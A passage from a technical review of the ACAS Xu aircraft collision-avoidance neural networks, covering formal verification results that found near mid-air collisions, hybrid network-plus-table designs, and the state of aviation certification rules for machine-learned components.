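The encounter with the slower intruder lasts 159 seconds. A long left turn puts the intruder directly behind the ownship, where the direction input jumps from −180 to 180 degrees (−π to π in the radians the networks use). Between two updates, the input changes from −179.3 to 179.4 degrees, although the intruder's direction changes by only 1.3 degrees. At that moment the advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, and the NMAC occurs 16 seconds later.

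Bak and Tran consider the jump a likely cause. The geometry partly supports this, since a continued weak left turn would have kept the aircraft about 700 feet apart. But the direction input also jumps in the other three encounters without changing the advisory. A simple test would be to compare the network's outputs for inputs of −180 and 180 degrees, which mean the same direction. The paper does not report this test.

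This collision also has the most ordinary speeds. A drone flying at 66 knots could easily meet an aircraft flying at 231 knots, whereas the intruders in the other three collisions fly at roughly the speed of sound.

The three level-flight encounters use only the five networks for a tau of zero. All five had passed the Reluplex check for an intruder close ahead and approaching.

### Where the proof succeeded

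Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and reduced the rounding steps to 250 feet and 50 feet per second. The search checked 3.7 million parts in about 32 minutes and found no path from a legal start to an NMAC. The rounded system is therefore safe at these ownship speeds for every intruder speed and heading in the range, at the same height or with changing height.

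The proof failed when the ownship's speed was lowered to between 950 and 1,000 feet per second. The rounded system was still safe in level flight, but when height changed, the search eventually found the real collision at 964 feet per second. Limiting the intruder's speed instead did not help, since there was still a collision at 390 feet per second.

The successful proof has little practical use for drones, because it requires the ownship to fly at 592 knots or more, faster than an airliner normally cruises. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide NMAC area in half a second, between two checks. Bak and Tran describe a known way to cover the time between checks but did not apply it. The recorded collisions are unaffected by this gap, because the aircraft are within 500 feet of each other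 at a check.

With the speeds fixed at the HorizontalCAS values of 200 and 185 feet per second, the method proved the rounded ACAS Xu system safe in 60.6 seconds. On 128 processors, that is at most about two CPU-hours, compared with 227 for the HorizontalCAS proof, whose networks are smaller. Part of the reduction comes from rounding the state, which changes the system. The HorizontalCAS proof covers the networks without that rounding.

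### What random simulation would have found

To see whether ordinary testing would have revealed the collisions, Bak and Tran simulated batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number Julian and colleagues had used for the first network. They kept the ideal conditions and sampled speeds and directions uniformly from their full ranges. The 100 batches in level flight averaged 17.07 NMACs each. The 100 with changing height averaged 0.07, or about seven NMACs in 150 million encounters, partly because an NMAC then also requires the simulation to start with the right value of tau.

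The level NMACs came mainly from slow ownships and fast intruders, with average speeds of 133.4 and 997.8 feet per second. (One sentence in the paper has the two the wrong way round.) Random simulation missed the more extreme cases:

| | Fastest ownship in a simulated NMAC | Fastest ownship in an NMAC reported from the search |
|---|---|---|
| Level flight | 452.3 feet per second | 881.6 feet per second |
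| Changing height | 343.0 feet per second | 964.1 feet per second |

In these simulations, roughly 3,900 of 1.5 million random level encounters would have brought the aircraft within 500 feet of each other if neither had turned. With the networks, only about 17 did, so the networks prevented more than 99 per cent of NMACs under these conditions. This figure is not an estimate for real traffic, because an intruder at the speed of sound was no less likely in the simulations than one at 100 knots.

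The networks' protection is very uneven. In one test problem that Sheikhi and Bak proposed in 2023, the ownship flies at 110.5 feet per second and the intruder at 1,018.6 on a fixed heading, and only the intruder's starting position varies. About 2,300 of a million level encounters ended in an NMAC. If the starting positions are spread evenly around the ownship, about 2,600 would come within 500 feet with no turns, so the networks offered almost no protection. Sheikhi and Bak were looking for failures, and this combination of speeds is not typical, but an average over all speeds would hide how poorly the networks perform in this case.

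### Later work on closed-loop safety

*CAREER* (Bak, 2024) describes a project, begun in August 2023, to develop the rounding approach for control networks with few inputs. It uses two of the ACAS Xu collisions as its example. One aim is to store irregularly shaped sets of states in decision diagrams. The 2022 search could store only sets without dents or holes, so it had to cut a set into pieces whenever the networks gave the required advisory in only part of it.

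Other researchers have kept working forwards. In *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues combined nnenum with Verse, a program that calculates how moving systems such as aircraft can behave over time. They followed the ownship from every starting position on a 2,000-foot line and included sensor noise. With the ownship at 148 feet per second and the intruder at 579, none of the ownship's possible paths crossed the intruder's. With the ownship at 690 and the intruder at 1,147, about half of them did. A crossing does not prove that the aircraft would collide, because they may reach that point at different times.

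*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks whether a network's outputs stay within the limits that Jeannin and colleagues proved safe for climbs and descents, instead of following the flight step by step. If they do, the result holds for an encounter of any length. If they do not, the method can list all the counterexamples. The check does not show whether the ACAS Xu networks' turns are safe.

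### Whether compression caused the collisions

Bak and Tran's search does not show whether compression caused the collisions, because they searched only the networks and did not run the same search on the original score table. The fault could lie in the table's policy, its grid or the compression. The preprint's title could give the impression that compression made a safe system unsafe. The version published at the 2022 NASA Formal Methods symposium is titled *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. The added words "Early Prototype" make clear that the result is not about the approved standard, but the title still leaves the cause unclear.

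The policy is a plausible source of the collisions because dynamic programming minimizes average cost, which does not guarantee safety against every intruder that flies straight. The updated table in the 2018 compression study also had near mid-air collisions (NMACs) in simulation, at about the same rate as the final networks, although those encounters included less favourable conditions.

The grid could also add errors. If the prototype table had as few speed values as the similar one built at MIT, its scores for a slow ownship may have been computed for a noticeably different speed. The scores used to train the network also don't cover speeds between the grid values.

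Some evidence also suggests that the compression contributed to the collisions. The released networks may lack the two repairs that Julian and colleagues made to the training. Stronger evidence comes from the direction input, which jumps between −180 and 180 degrees when the intruder crosses behind the ownship. A correct table has the same scores at both values, so any difference between a network's scores there comes from the compression. Even if the scores differ, the table might advise the same change of direction once the intruder has crossed.

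A different choice among the five outputs would have prevented each of the recorded collisions, so the speeds alone do not explain them. Even an ownship at 100 feet per second has about 46 seconds before a head-on intruder at top speed arrives from 60,760 feet, which is enough time to turn 90 degrees and move almost 2,000 feet to the side. Some collisions may be unavoidable if a fast intruder can also turn, but the search did not include such intruders.

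Anyone with the original table could narrow down the cause by replaying the four encounters with it. If the table also led to an NMAC, compression would not be the only cause. Running the full search on the table would also work, since the method only needs the controller's output in each state. By late 2026, nobody appears to have published either test. Christensen and colleagues repair the networks by treating the table as the specification and correcting every stored state in which a network disagrees with it. This can remove errors introduced by compression, but it would preserve any collision that the table itself allows.

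## A hybrid design: neural networks with a conventional backup

Engineers can tolerate a network that is sometimes wrong if another component takes over in exactly those situations. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey et al., 2021) proposed such a design for ACAS Xu a year before Bak and Tran published the collisions they had found. The design uses neural networks in most states and keeps part of the original table, called the *safety net*, for the rest.

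The proposal came from a French working group that since April 2019 had brought together machine learning researchers and certification specialists from aviation, rail, road transport and energy. Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, calls ACAS Xu the "simplest situation" because the network imitates a table whose answers are known. The group's other example, a network that recognises railway signals, has no such table, since nobody can list the right answer for every possible image.

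### Matching the table between grid points

The system is intended to keep intruders out of a protected volume around the ownship. Its operating domain is the range of inputs that the table covers. The 2021 study covers only turn advisories with tau at zero. Within that domain, it requires the controller to give the same advisories as the table.

Agreement at the grid points would not be enough, because real encounters nearly always lie between them. Damour and colleagues therefore divide the domain into cells whose corners are neighbouring grid points. For each cell, they compare the advisories the table gives at the corners with those the network can give anywhere in the cell. The network matches the table if

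*advisories of the network in the cell* ⊆ *advisories of the table at its corners*.

Suppose distance is the only variable, and the table gives a strong left turn at 4,000 feet and COC at 5,000 and 7,000 feet. Between 5,000 and 7,000 feet, the network must output COC everywhere. If it outputs a weak left turn at 5,900 feet, the cell fails, even if the network matches the table at both grid points. Between 4,000 and 5,000 feet, the network may output either a strong left turn or COC, because the table does not specify where the advisory changes.

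The table allows only one advisory in 87 per cent of cells, but the condition is looser in the others. If a cell's corners include both a strong left and a strong right turn, the network may give either one anywhere in the cell, even the opposite of what the table gives at the nearest corner. The hybrid can therefore behave differently from the table even where verification succeeds.

### Verifying the cells

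The researchers first ran DeepPoly, a fast tool that computes bounds on a network's outputs. It either confirms that a cell matches or gives no answer. They passed the unresolved cells to two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet. They added any cell that still lacked a proof to the safety net, whether or not the network was wrong there.

To limit the work, Damour and colleagues fixed the ownship's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414, which left 304,000 cells. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes for each set of networks, and the exact solvers took 48 to 63 hours. Damour and colleagues argue that the fixed speeds are usually the worst case, because slower aircraft get similar advisories. Bak and Tran's results are a reason for caution, since the ownship flew at 140 feet per second or less in three of the four collisions they recorded.

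The Toulouse AI institute ANITI later reported results for several sets of networks, including tests in which both speeds vary. With 11 steps in each speed, the number of cells rises to about 36.8 million. The figures come from ANITI's *CertifAI* (2023):

| Networks | Verified, fixed speeds | Time | Verified, varying speeds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released ACAS Xu networks | 84% | 5 days | – | Over a year |
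| "Adversarial" | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
| "Corner" | 90% | 32 hours | – | Over a month |
| "Deellip" | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

The labels appear to refer to different training methods. Deel-lip is a software library that limits how quickly a network's outputs can change as its inputs change, which makes the outputs easier to bound. When the speeds varied, the deel-lip networks took about a tenth as long to verify as the "adversarial" ones, and the share of cells that passed was only half a percentage point lower.

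These shares count every cell equally, although some cells matter far more than others. In the 2021 study, the table gives COC in 95 per cent of states beyond 10,000 feet, but in only 15 per cent of states within 5,000 feet. The networks were less accurate at short range, and most of the cells that needed the exact solvers were ones where the table advises a turn. The safety net is therefore likely to be used most when the aircraft are close.

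### Switching between network and table

In flight, a *check module* compares the current state with the stored list of unverified cells. If the state lies in one of them, the controller uses the table extract; otherwise it runs the network. The choice depends only on the state of the encounter, not on the network's apparent confidence, so engineers can determine in advance which component will respond.

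The switch is an extra component that needs certifying. Damour and colleagues answer that it contains no machine learning, so existing software standards apply, and that avionics designers regularly use an approved fallback to reduce safety risks. This precedent supports the design but does not establish how much assurance each part needs. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) note that the aviation literature has relatively little guidance on how a system's architecture affects the allocation of safety requirements or how easy the system is to assure.

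The list of cells also has to be complete. If a verifier wrongly passes a cell because of a rounding error, the check module will send states in that cell to the network, and nothing will correct the network's output. The safety argument therefore depends on the verification tools as well.

### How much memory the backup takes

The backup needs little storage. With fixed speeds, each cell has a lower and an upper limit for each of three variables, stored as six four-byte numbers, or 24 bytes. The list for the released networks takes up 974 kilobytes, or about 40,600 cells. The 2021 paper gives about 4 kilobytes for each of two newly trained sets, but Christensen and colleagues attribute backups of 162 and 39 kilobytes to the same study.

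Sources differ on the size of the networks. Christensen and colleagues give 122 megabytes for the version with 50 units per layer, but that is enough space for over 2,000 networks of the released size. ANITI's figure of 3 megabytes for 45 networks is much more plausible.

The backup grows rapidly once the speeds vary. The best networks in ANITI's test left about 2.4 million cells unverified. Storing two limits for each of five variables takes 40 bytes per cell, or 97 megabytes in total for just one value of tau. Boniol and colleagues put the networks and safety net at about 65 megabytes with one variable fixed. If each of the ten values of tau in their tables needed a list as long as ANITI's, the lists would take almost a gigabyte, far above the original target of 120 megabytes.

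Better encoding would save memory. One bit per cell is enough to mark which cells need the backup, which comes to 4.6 megabytes for 36.8 million cells, plus the table extract itself. Damour and colleagues report that the backup shrinks as the networks get larger, and they suggest compressing the networks themselves.

### The open-source versions

Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center released the first open-source safety nets in 2026, for HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the software rounds each state to the nearest grid point. The guarantee is complete for the rounded system but, unlike the cell method's, doesn't cover what the networks would do between grid points.

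| | HorizontalCAS | VerticalCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Networks | 3.4 MB | 1.5 MB |
| Safety net | 1.6 MB | 232 MB |
| Average time per advisory on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |
| All advisories stored directly, one byte each | 2.2 MB | 36.5 MB |

The last row follows from the number of grid points, and it undermines the case for using networks here. The researchers trained the networks to output only the best advisory, without the scores. A plain list of advisories provides the same information, is never wrong at a grid point and takes less memory than either hybrid. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact encoding would shrink the VerticalCAS hybrid to about 21 megabytes, making it smaller than the plain list. For HorizontalCAS, the networks alone are larger than the list.

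They calculated their reported memory reductions, almost a thousandfold for HorizontalCAS, by comparing these simplified systems with the much larger ACAS Xu table, which requires 4 gigabytes. They acknowledge that a full-scale safety net would be considerably larger than theirs.

### The assurance case

An *assurance case* sets out why people should accept a claim about a system and what evidence supports it. The one for the hybrid controller has 120 elements. Damour and colleagues show several branches, including this one on robustness:

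- **Claim.** The developers have identified and mitigated the real situations in which the networks are not robust.
- **Argument.** The cells cover the whole operating domain. In each one, either the networks match the table or the controller switches to the table.
- **Evidence.** The solvers' results show which cells match, and the design of the check module and safety net shows what happens in the others.

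The notation also includes *defeaters*, reasons why a conclusion might be false. On another branch, the defeater is that agreement with standardized data may not show that the system meets its operational needs. The developers respond with simulations that compare the hybrid with the real table in complete encounters.

The robustness branch is logically clear, but its claim is broader than the 2021 evidence supports, because the verified cells cover only one pair of speeds and one value of tau. ANITI's later test partly fills this gap by varying the speeds.

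Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, developed the argument into reusable patterns and linked them to a draft aviation standard for machine learning. As Christensen and colleagues summarize it, the central argument is that the table is the formal specification, so checking the network against it over the whole domain exhaustively verifies the requirements, and the safety net corrects every remaining disagreement. Gabreau and colleagues caution that they interpreted an unfinished draft and that parts of the argument may have to change.

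### When the table itself is wrong

If the table would also have turned the ownship into the path of a faster intruder, as the networks did in Bak and Tran's tail chase, the hybrid would do the same. Damour and colleagues reply that the authorities have already recognised the standardized tables. This simplifies certification because the applicant only has to show that compression adds no new danger, but it does not establish that the tables prevent collisions.

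To supplement that answer and the simulations, the researchers planned to analyse the moving aircraft and the controller together. Clavière, who took part in the 2021 study, developed two tools for such checks in a doctoral thesis. According to ISAE-SUPAERO's *Soutenance de thèse* (2023), one compares a network with the controller it imitates, and the other, SAMBA, checks whether the complete system can reach an unsafe state.

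Boniol and colleagues tested the tables directly against the ten Reluplex properties. Six held in every case they checked, while properties 1, 2, 5 and 7 failed after some previous advisories. They conclude that properties proved on the networks can be false for the tables, and ask whether the table or the operational property should count as the truth.

The results support that conclusion less strongly than they seem to. Katz and colleagues examined properties 5 and 7 only where the previous advisory was COC, and there the tables satisfy both. Properties 1 and 2 concern scores, which Boniol and colleagues' decision diagrams do not store, so the diagrams cannot be used to test those properties as originally written. The tables also satisfy property 8, which one of the released networks violates, so a safety net built from the tables would correct that kind of error.

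The cell check covers only the advisory with the best score, so a network can pass in every cell and still rank the second-best advisory wrongly. The proof of equivalence with the table therefore applies only to one intruder in a known position, without online costs. Extending it would require bounding the errors in all five scores, and probably a larger backup.

### From hybrid networks to exact compression

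Boniol's doctoral project at ISAE-SUPAERO, an aerospace university in Toulouse, began with neural networks. Its advertisement, ISAE-SUPAERO's *Thèse Concorde ACAS-XU/NN* (2023), cited the hybrid design and named Pagetti as a prospective supervisor. It proposed studying recurrent networks, which retain information from earlier inputs, and networks that keep learning in flight to predict what an uncooperative intruder will do. Both kinds of network would have been much harder to compare with a fixed table.

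A 2025 preprint listed in Boniol's *Publications* still dealt with mitigating the networks' errors. By 2026, Boniol and colleagues had turned instead to their exact binary decision diagrams, which need neither a safety net nor a switch. The researchers can also use the diagrams to check relations between variables. For example, they confirmed that the tables always give COC when an intruder is directly behind the ownship, flying no faster than it and at least 8,500 feet away.

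Some of this work has reached embedded hardware. ANITI's ACETONE program converts a trained network into C code that engineers can trace and analyse. The code's outputs differ from the original network's by about one millionth. One ACAS Xu network from the 2021 study took 533,767 processor cycles on an ARM Cortex-A15, or about half a millisecond at one gigahertz. For a simpler ARM processor, an analysis tool calculated an upper limit of 6.1 million cycles. These figures are for a single network, without the check module or safety net.

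Boniol and colleagues ran one of their diagrams on a programmable chip. It always produced a result within 2.2 microseconds, whereas the slowest result on one small embedded computer took almost 6 milliseconds. The diagram used over 70 per cent of the chip's internal memory, so the chip could not hold all five. Both groups used development hardware, and neither appears to have demonstrated a complete hybrid controller on a certified aircraft computer.

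## What aviation certification asks of a learned component

Before any of these controllers can fly on an approved aircraft, a manufacturer has to convince an aviation authority that the software is safe enough for its job. For hand-written software, manufacturers usually follow DO-178C, an RTCA standard that EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. Both the FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs in the EU, accept it. A lookup table fits this standard without much trouble, but neural networks that do the same job fit it badly, even if they give almost the same advisories.

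### How software gets approval today

Safety engineers first ask what would happen if a function failed. The severity of the effect sets the *assurance level* of its software. Perotto, Fernandes Pires and colleagues, in *Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical Components Using AIDGE*, summarize the five levels:

| Level | Effect of a failure | How far engineers must trace the requirements |
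|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: safe flight or landing becomes impossible | To the executable program |
| B | Hazardous: serious injuries, perhaps deaths | To the source code |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margins, perhaps injuries | To the source code |
| D | Minor: some inconvenience | Tests against the requirements are enough |
| E | None | No demands |

If collision avoidance logic fails to give an advisory, the aircraft are roughly as badly off as they would be without the system. A wrong advisory is worse, because it can steer the ownship into an aircraft that would have passed safely. A safety assessment could therefore plausibly put this software at level B.

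At the higher levels, DO-178C requires engineers to specify what the software must do, break this into detailed requirements, and link each piece of code to the requirement it serves. They derive tests from the requirements and measure *structural coverage*, the extent to which those tests execute the code. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself.

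Suppose the system is required to give no advisories below 1,000 feet. Tests at 900 and 1,100 feet exercise both outcomes of the corresponding line of code. Suppose a programmer has also left in a line that switches off advisories above 40,000 feet. No requirement covers that line, so no test triggers it. The coverage measurement exposes the line, and somebody has to justify or remove it.

### Where the table passes and the networks do not

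The code that reads a score table is short. It finds the right entries, adds the online costs and picks the best advisory. Engineers can write a requirement for each step, and a modest number of tests will cover every branch.

Engineers learn little about the 600 million scores from those tests, but they can check the data separately from the code that reads it. DO-386 specifies the tables, so a manufacturer can compare its copy with the reference number by number and then run the standard's test encounters. Each score also has a plain meaning, which is the expected cost of one advisory in one state. The standards committees settled whether the scores were good enough before the manufacturer started.

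The 45 networks contain 598,725 weights and constants, none of which has a meaning of its own. A single weight in the third layer may affect the advisories over much of the input range, and no requirement specifies its value. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer name this missing link between weights and requirements as one of the main obstacles to certification. They work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace.

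Code coverage also loses its value as a measure of how thoroughly the software has been tested. A program that evaluates a ReLU network is essentially a loop that multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero. Almost any input leaves some of the 300 hidden units active and others inactive, so one evaluation executes every statement and takes both branches. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage. Writing out the network as 300 separate decisions would require more tests, but they could still miss a fault that appears only when a particular combination of units is active.

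Coverage is equally uninformative about the scores in a table, but engineers can check the table in another way. They can do part of this check on the networks too. At the speed of the MIT experiment with rounded inputs, evaluating all 120 million stored states would take about two minutes. This would not check the networks' outputs between those states, which come from training rather than from a simple written rule like the one in the lookup code.

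The training software raises a different problem. If a tool does part of the engineers' work and nobody checks its output, existing practice requires *qualification*, meaning evidence that the tool is reliable. Common training frameworks come without such evidence. Perotto and colleagues add that the modules that transfer a network from TensorFlow or PyTorch to the target computer are often proprietary or opaque. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires applicants to qualify the training environment only if their safety argument relies on it, and EASA prefers them to rely on it as little as possible and examine the finished network. That is practical for ACAS Xu because there is a table to compare the network with, but applicants must then show that the comparison program is reliable.

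Randomness is a smaller obstacle than people sometimes assume. A trained ReLU network always gives the same output for the same input on the same computer. Training usually involves random choices, but Perotto and colleagues want developers to make those choices repeatable too, so that anyone can reproduce the network. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of its working group on AI, nonetheless describes AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic.

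A network is harder to certify than the tables partly because the manufacturer has to justify it, a job the standards committees did for the tables. If RTCA had published 45 networks in DO-386 instead of the tables, a manufacturer could have compared its weights with the reference just as easily, but the committees would have had to justify the networks.

### Why ACAS Xu is an easy case

EASA has studied the ACAS Xu networks alongside two harder applications, a program that transcribes air traffic control speech and one that finds damage in photographs of aircraft, in a project called Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) (EASA, 2024). Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out the project between May 2022 and May 2024, with 1.475 million euros from the EU. They looked for practical ways to meet EASA's objectives for data, performance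 on new inputs and robustness.

The damage detector shows why a learned component is hard to certify without a reference function. Nobody can list every photograph that an inspector might take, and the training data included 3,659 photographs of dents but only 28 of lightning strikes. The detector reached about 62 per cent accuracy on dents and 41 per cent on lightning strikes, against a target of 95 per cent.

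The ACAS Xu table gives the right advisory for every stored state, so the training data are complete by construction. The inputs are few and have fixed ranges. MLEAP required only that the controller produce a result every second, work over the whole range of the tables and behave similarly to the reference system. The networks also stop learning before installation, so engineers know exactly which function they have to examine.

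The MLEAP team trained 45 networks, each with six hidden layers, aiming for 100 per cent agreement with the tables. The networks performed well but missed that target. Clear of conflict (COC) is by far the most common advisory in the data, so mistakes on the rarer turn advisories have little effect on training. The team considered giving the rare advisories more weight and adding data, but found it hard to tell whether either helped the networks on new inputs.

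One of EASA's objectives asks for a numerical guarantee that a network will perform about as well on new inputs as on those in the tests. The simplest guarantee of this kind uses *n* independent random test cases. Except with a small probability δ,

true error rate ≤ measured error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

With a million test cases and δ set to one in a million, the last term is 0.0026. If the network gives the wrong advisory in 2 per cent of the tests, its true error rate is almost certainly no more than 2.26 per cent. The MLEAP team also tried 17 more elaborate bounds, most of which account for how the network was trained or how complex it is. These bounds were too loose to be useful for deep networks. Some were tight for small networks with a lot of data, and ACAS Xu fits that description.

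A bound on the average error does not limit where the errors occur. A network could be wrong in every tail chase like the one Bak and Tran found and still meet the bound, because tail chases are a small share of all encounters. Proofs that cover whole regions of inputs avoid this problem. The MLEAP team rated formal methods suitable for showing that a trained network is stable and that it can never reach a forbidden output. The team ruled out sampling and field trials for showing the latter because they cannot give a strong enough guarantee.

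### What stays hard

Certification distinguishes *verification*, showing that software meets its requirements, from *validation*, showing that the requirements are the right ones. Comparing the network with the table is verification. It does not show whether the table prevents collisions, and the requirement to behave "similarly" is vague for a network that does not match the table everywhere. A weak left turn in place of a strong one may be harmless in one state and lead to an NMAC in another. Engineers can find out only by following the whole encounter, so a manufacturer that replaces the table has to redo some of the validation the standards committees had finished.

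The verified network and the code on the aircraft are slightly different functions because the two computers round differently. EASA's guidance requires applicants to document every conversion of a trained network and show that it does not make the behaviour worse. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers cannot establish this by checking the software and hardware separately and have to test them together. Changing the computer later requires a new analysis of the effects, since the earlier approval does not carry over automatically.

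A safety margin in the proof can absorb most rounding differences. If no score on the aircraft differs from the verified score by more than ε, then the right advisory still wins on the aircraft whenever it beats all the others by more than 2ε in the verified network. ANITI's generated code differs from the original network by about one millionth, so a lead of a few millionths would be enough if the difference never gets larger. Somebody would have to prove that for every input, because measurements cover only the inputs tested. Near the boundary between two advisories, the lead is too small and rounding can decide which one is issued. This does no harm in the cells where the table allows both advisories.

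Networks should do well on timing because they do the same multiplications for every input. Authorities nevertheless want a calculated upper limit on the running time as well as measurements, since a fast average does not guarantee that every run will finish in time. In the tests of ANITI's code, the calculated limit for one ARM processor was more than ten times the running time measured on another. Thirty intruders might require 300 evaluations. At one gigahertz, these would take 0.16 seconds based on the measured time but 1.8 seconds based on the calculated limit, and only one second is available. This comparison is rough because the processors differ.

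The verifier, the program that proves a network has a property, also needs scrutiny, because nothing on the aircraft would reveal that it had wrongly accepted a network. Qualifying a large verifier that its developers keep changing would be laborious. If the verifier writes out its proofs, qualifying only the small program that checks them would be easier.

### The rules in late 2026

Regulators and industry recognised early that DO-178C would not be enough. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed the existing standards for software, hardware and whole systems and set out what a new one would need. SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 have been writing that standard together, as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EASA writes general rules first, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual applications.

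| | Status | Kinds of learning covered | Assurance levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Draft in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026 | Offline supervised learning | C and D |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Published in March 2024 | Mainly offline supervised learning | C and D at first |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 3 | Released for comment on 3 June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI | – |
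| EASA's first proposed rules, NPA 2025-07 | Published on 10 November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 | AI that assists people or works with them | – |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024 | Networks that no longer learn in use, at first | Low levels first, such as D |

The ACAS Xu networks are a clear example of *offline supervised learning*, in which developers train a network on examples with known answers before it goes into use. Their use on drones would also fall within ED-324, since SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, states that the draft applies to both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The obstacle is the assurance level, because applicants cannot use the standard for a function that the safety assessment puts above level C. The committees have not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

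The draft adds a stage between designing the whole system and writing its software. During this stage, developers set requirements for the network, check that the data suit those requirements, train the network and verify the result. They must then preserve its performance when they turn it into ordinary software, to which DO-178C still applies. The draft treats safety largely as reaching performance thresholds and accepting some error. Most learned functions have no alternative, but ACAS Xu could use a much clearer threshold, which is that the network must agree with the table in every stored state.

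The standard has taken longer than planned. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), and SAE planned a second ballot for March 2026. The two bodies were then aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE had listed the end of December as its target. It is unclear whether the final text has been published. A second issue will cover further methods, including reinforcement learning.

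EASA's policy began with a 2020 roadmap, which it revised in May 2023. Its concept papers set out what it expects from applicants until there are binding rules. They classify AI systems by how much control people keep. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems share the work under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E. An ACAS Xu network whose advisories a remote pilot flies by hand would probably belong to Level 1. One that steers the drone itself would belong to Level 2 or 3, depending on whether a pilot supervises it. EASA (2026) addressed Level 3 for the first time in its proposed Issue 3 and asked for comments by 12 August.

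The binding rules are at an earlier stage. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) describes its first proposal as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, as of September 2026, the agency had not yet published its responses to the comments. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation.

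For now, EASA accepts only applications in which no part of the learned component is at level A or B. It also does not lower a component's level merely because the component is part of a larger system. Adding a conventional safety net would therefore not automatically allow the ACAS Xu networks to be approved at a lower level. The manufacturer would have to show that the networks' errors cannot reach the aircraft's controls.

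In its roadmap, the FAA tells applicants to use existing procedures unless these are clearly inadequate, and to start with functions whose failure would do little harm. It names drones and cargo flights as good ways to gain experience. When something new requires new evidence, the agency and the applicant agree on that evidence in a document called an *issue paper*.

The closest precedent for ACAS Xu is a compact neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. It replaced a conventional algorithm that needed a lot of computation. The FAA approved an issue paper setting out how to show that the network complies with the regulations. The evidence includes a description of the network and its operating conditions, an account of the training data and process, and test results. As with ACAS Xu, the network replaces a function that engineers already understand.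 But the altitude recommendation is at level D, and a pilot can ignore a poor one and lose little more than fuel, whereas a remote pilot may have only a few seconds to notice a poor collision avoidance advisory.

The FAA also has reservations about ED-324. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the agency thinks the draft focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the finished product. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained network, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. For ACAS Xu, engineers could calculate most of these directly from the table and the networks.

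No authority appears to have certified a collision avoidance system whose logic is a neural network. DO-386 prescribes tables, and neither ED-324 nor EASA's present policy would accommodate such a system at level B.

### Proofs, more memory or a better table

In *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*, a thesis prepared with Airbus, Vidot (2022) argues that machine learning cannot yet meet some certification objectives and proposes formal proofs as part of the remedy. A proof covers every input in a region and applies to the finished network, regardless of how developers trained it. It therefore provides evidence about the product, which the FAA wants.

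DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, already lets manufacturers of conventional software replace some tests with proofs, as long as the proof method never declares a property true when it might be false. EASA is exploring whether to accept formal analysis of neural networks as evidence, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. The weak point is the choice of what to prove. Proofs of the ten Reluplex properties would not persuade a regulator that the system prevents collisions, and a proof that the network agrees with the table would not show that the table itself is safe.

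Others would rather avoid certifying a neural network. Boniol and colleagues built exact decision diagrams from the tables, and these need no new theory of learning. More memory would also help. Even at two bytes per score, the prototype's table was ten times the original memory target, but it is only a little over twice the 512 megabytes of one current flight management computer. New hardware is expensive to certify, but manufacturers know how to do it, whereas there is no agreed procedure yet for certifying a neural network at level B.

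The history of avionics software supports this second group. Vidot recalls that some features of object-oriented programming never made it into safety-critical systems, mainly because their benefits did not justify the cost of development and validation. Machine learning has attracted more interest because it can do things that conventional programs can hardly do, such as recognising obstacles in a camera image. But conventional programs can already choose a turn from seven numbers. The benefit of a network here is that it saves memory, and the diagrams save as much without requiring new kinds of evidence. However, the diagrams store only the best advisory, so a system that has to weigh several intruders would still need the scores.
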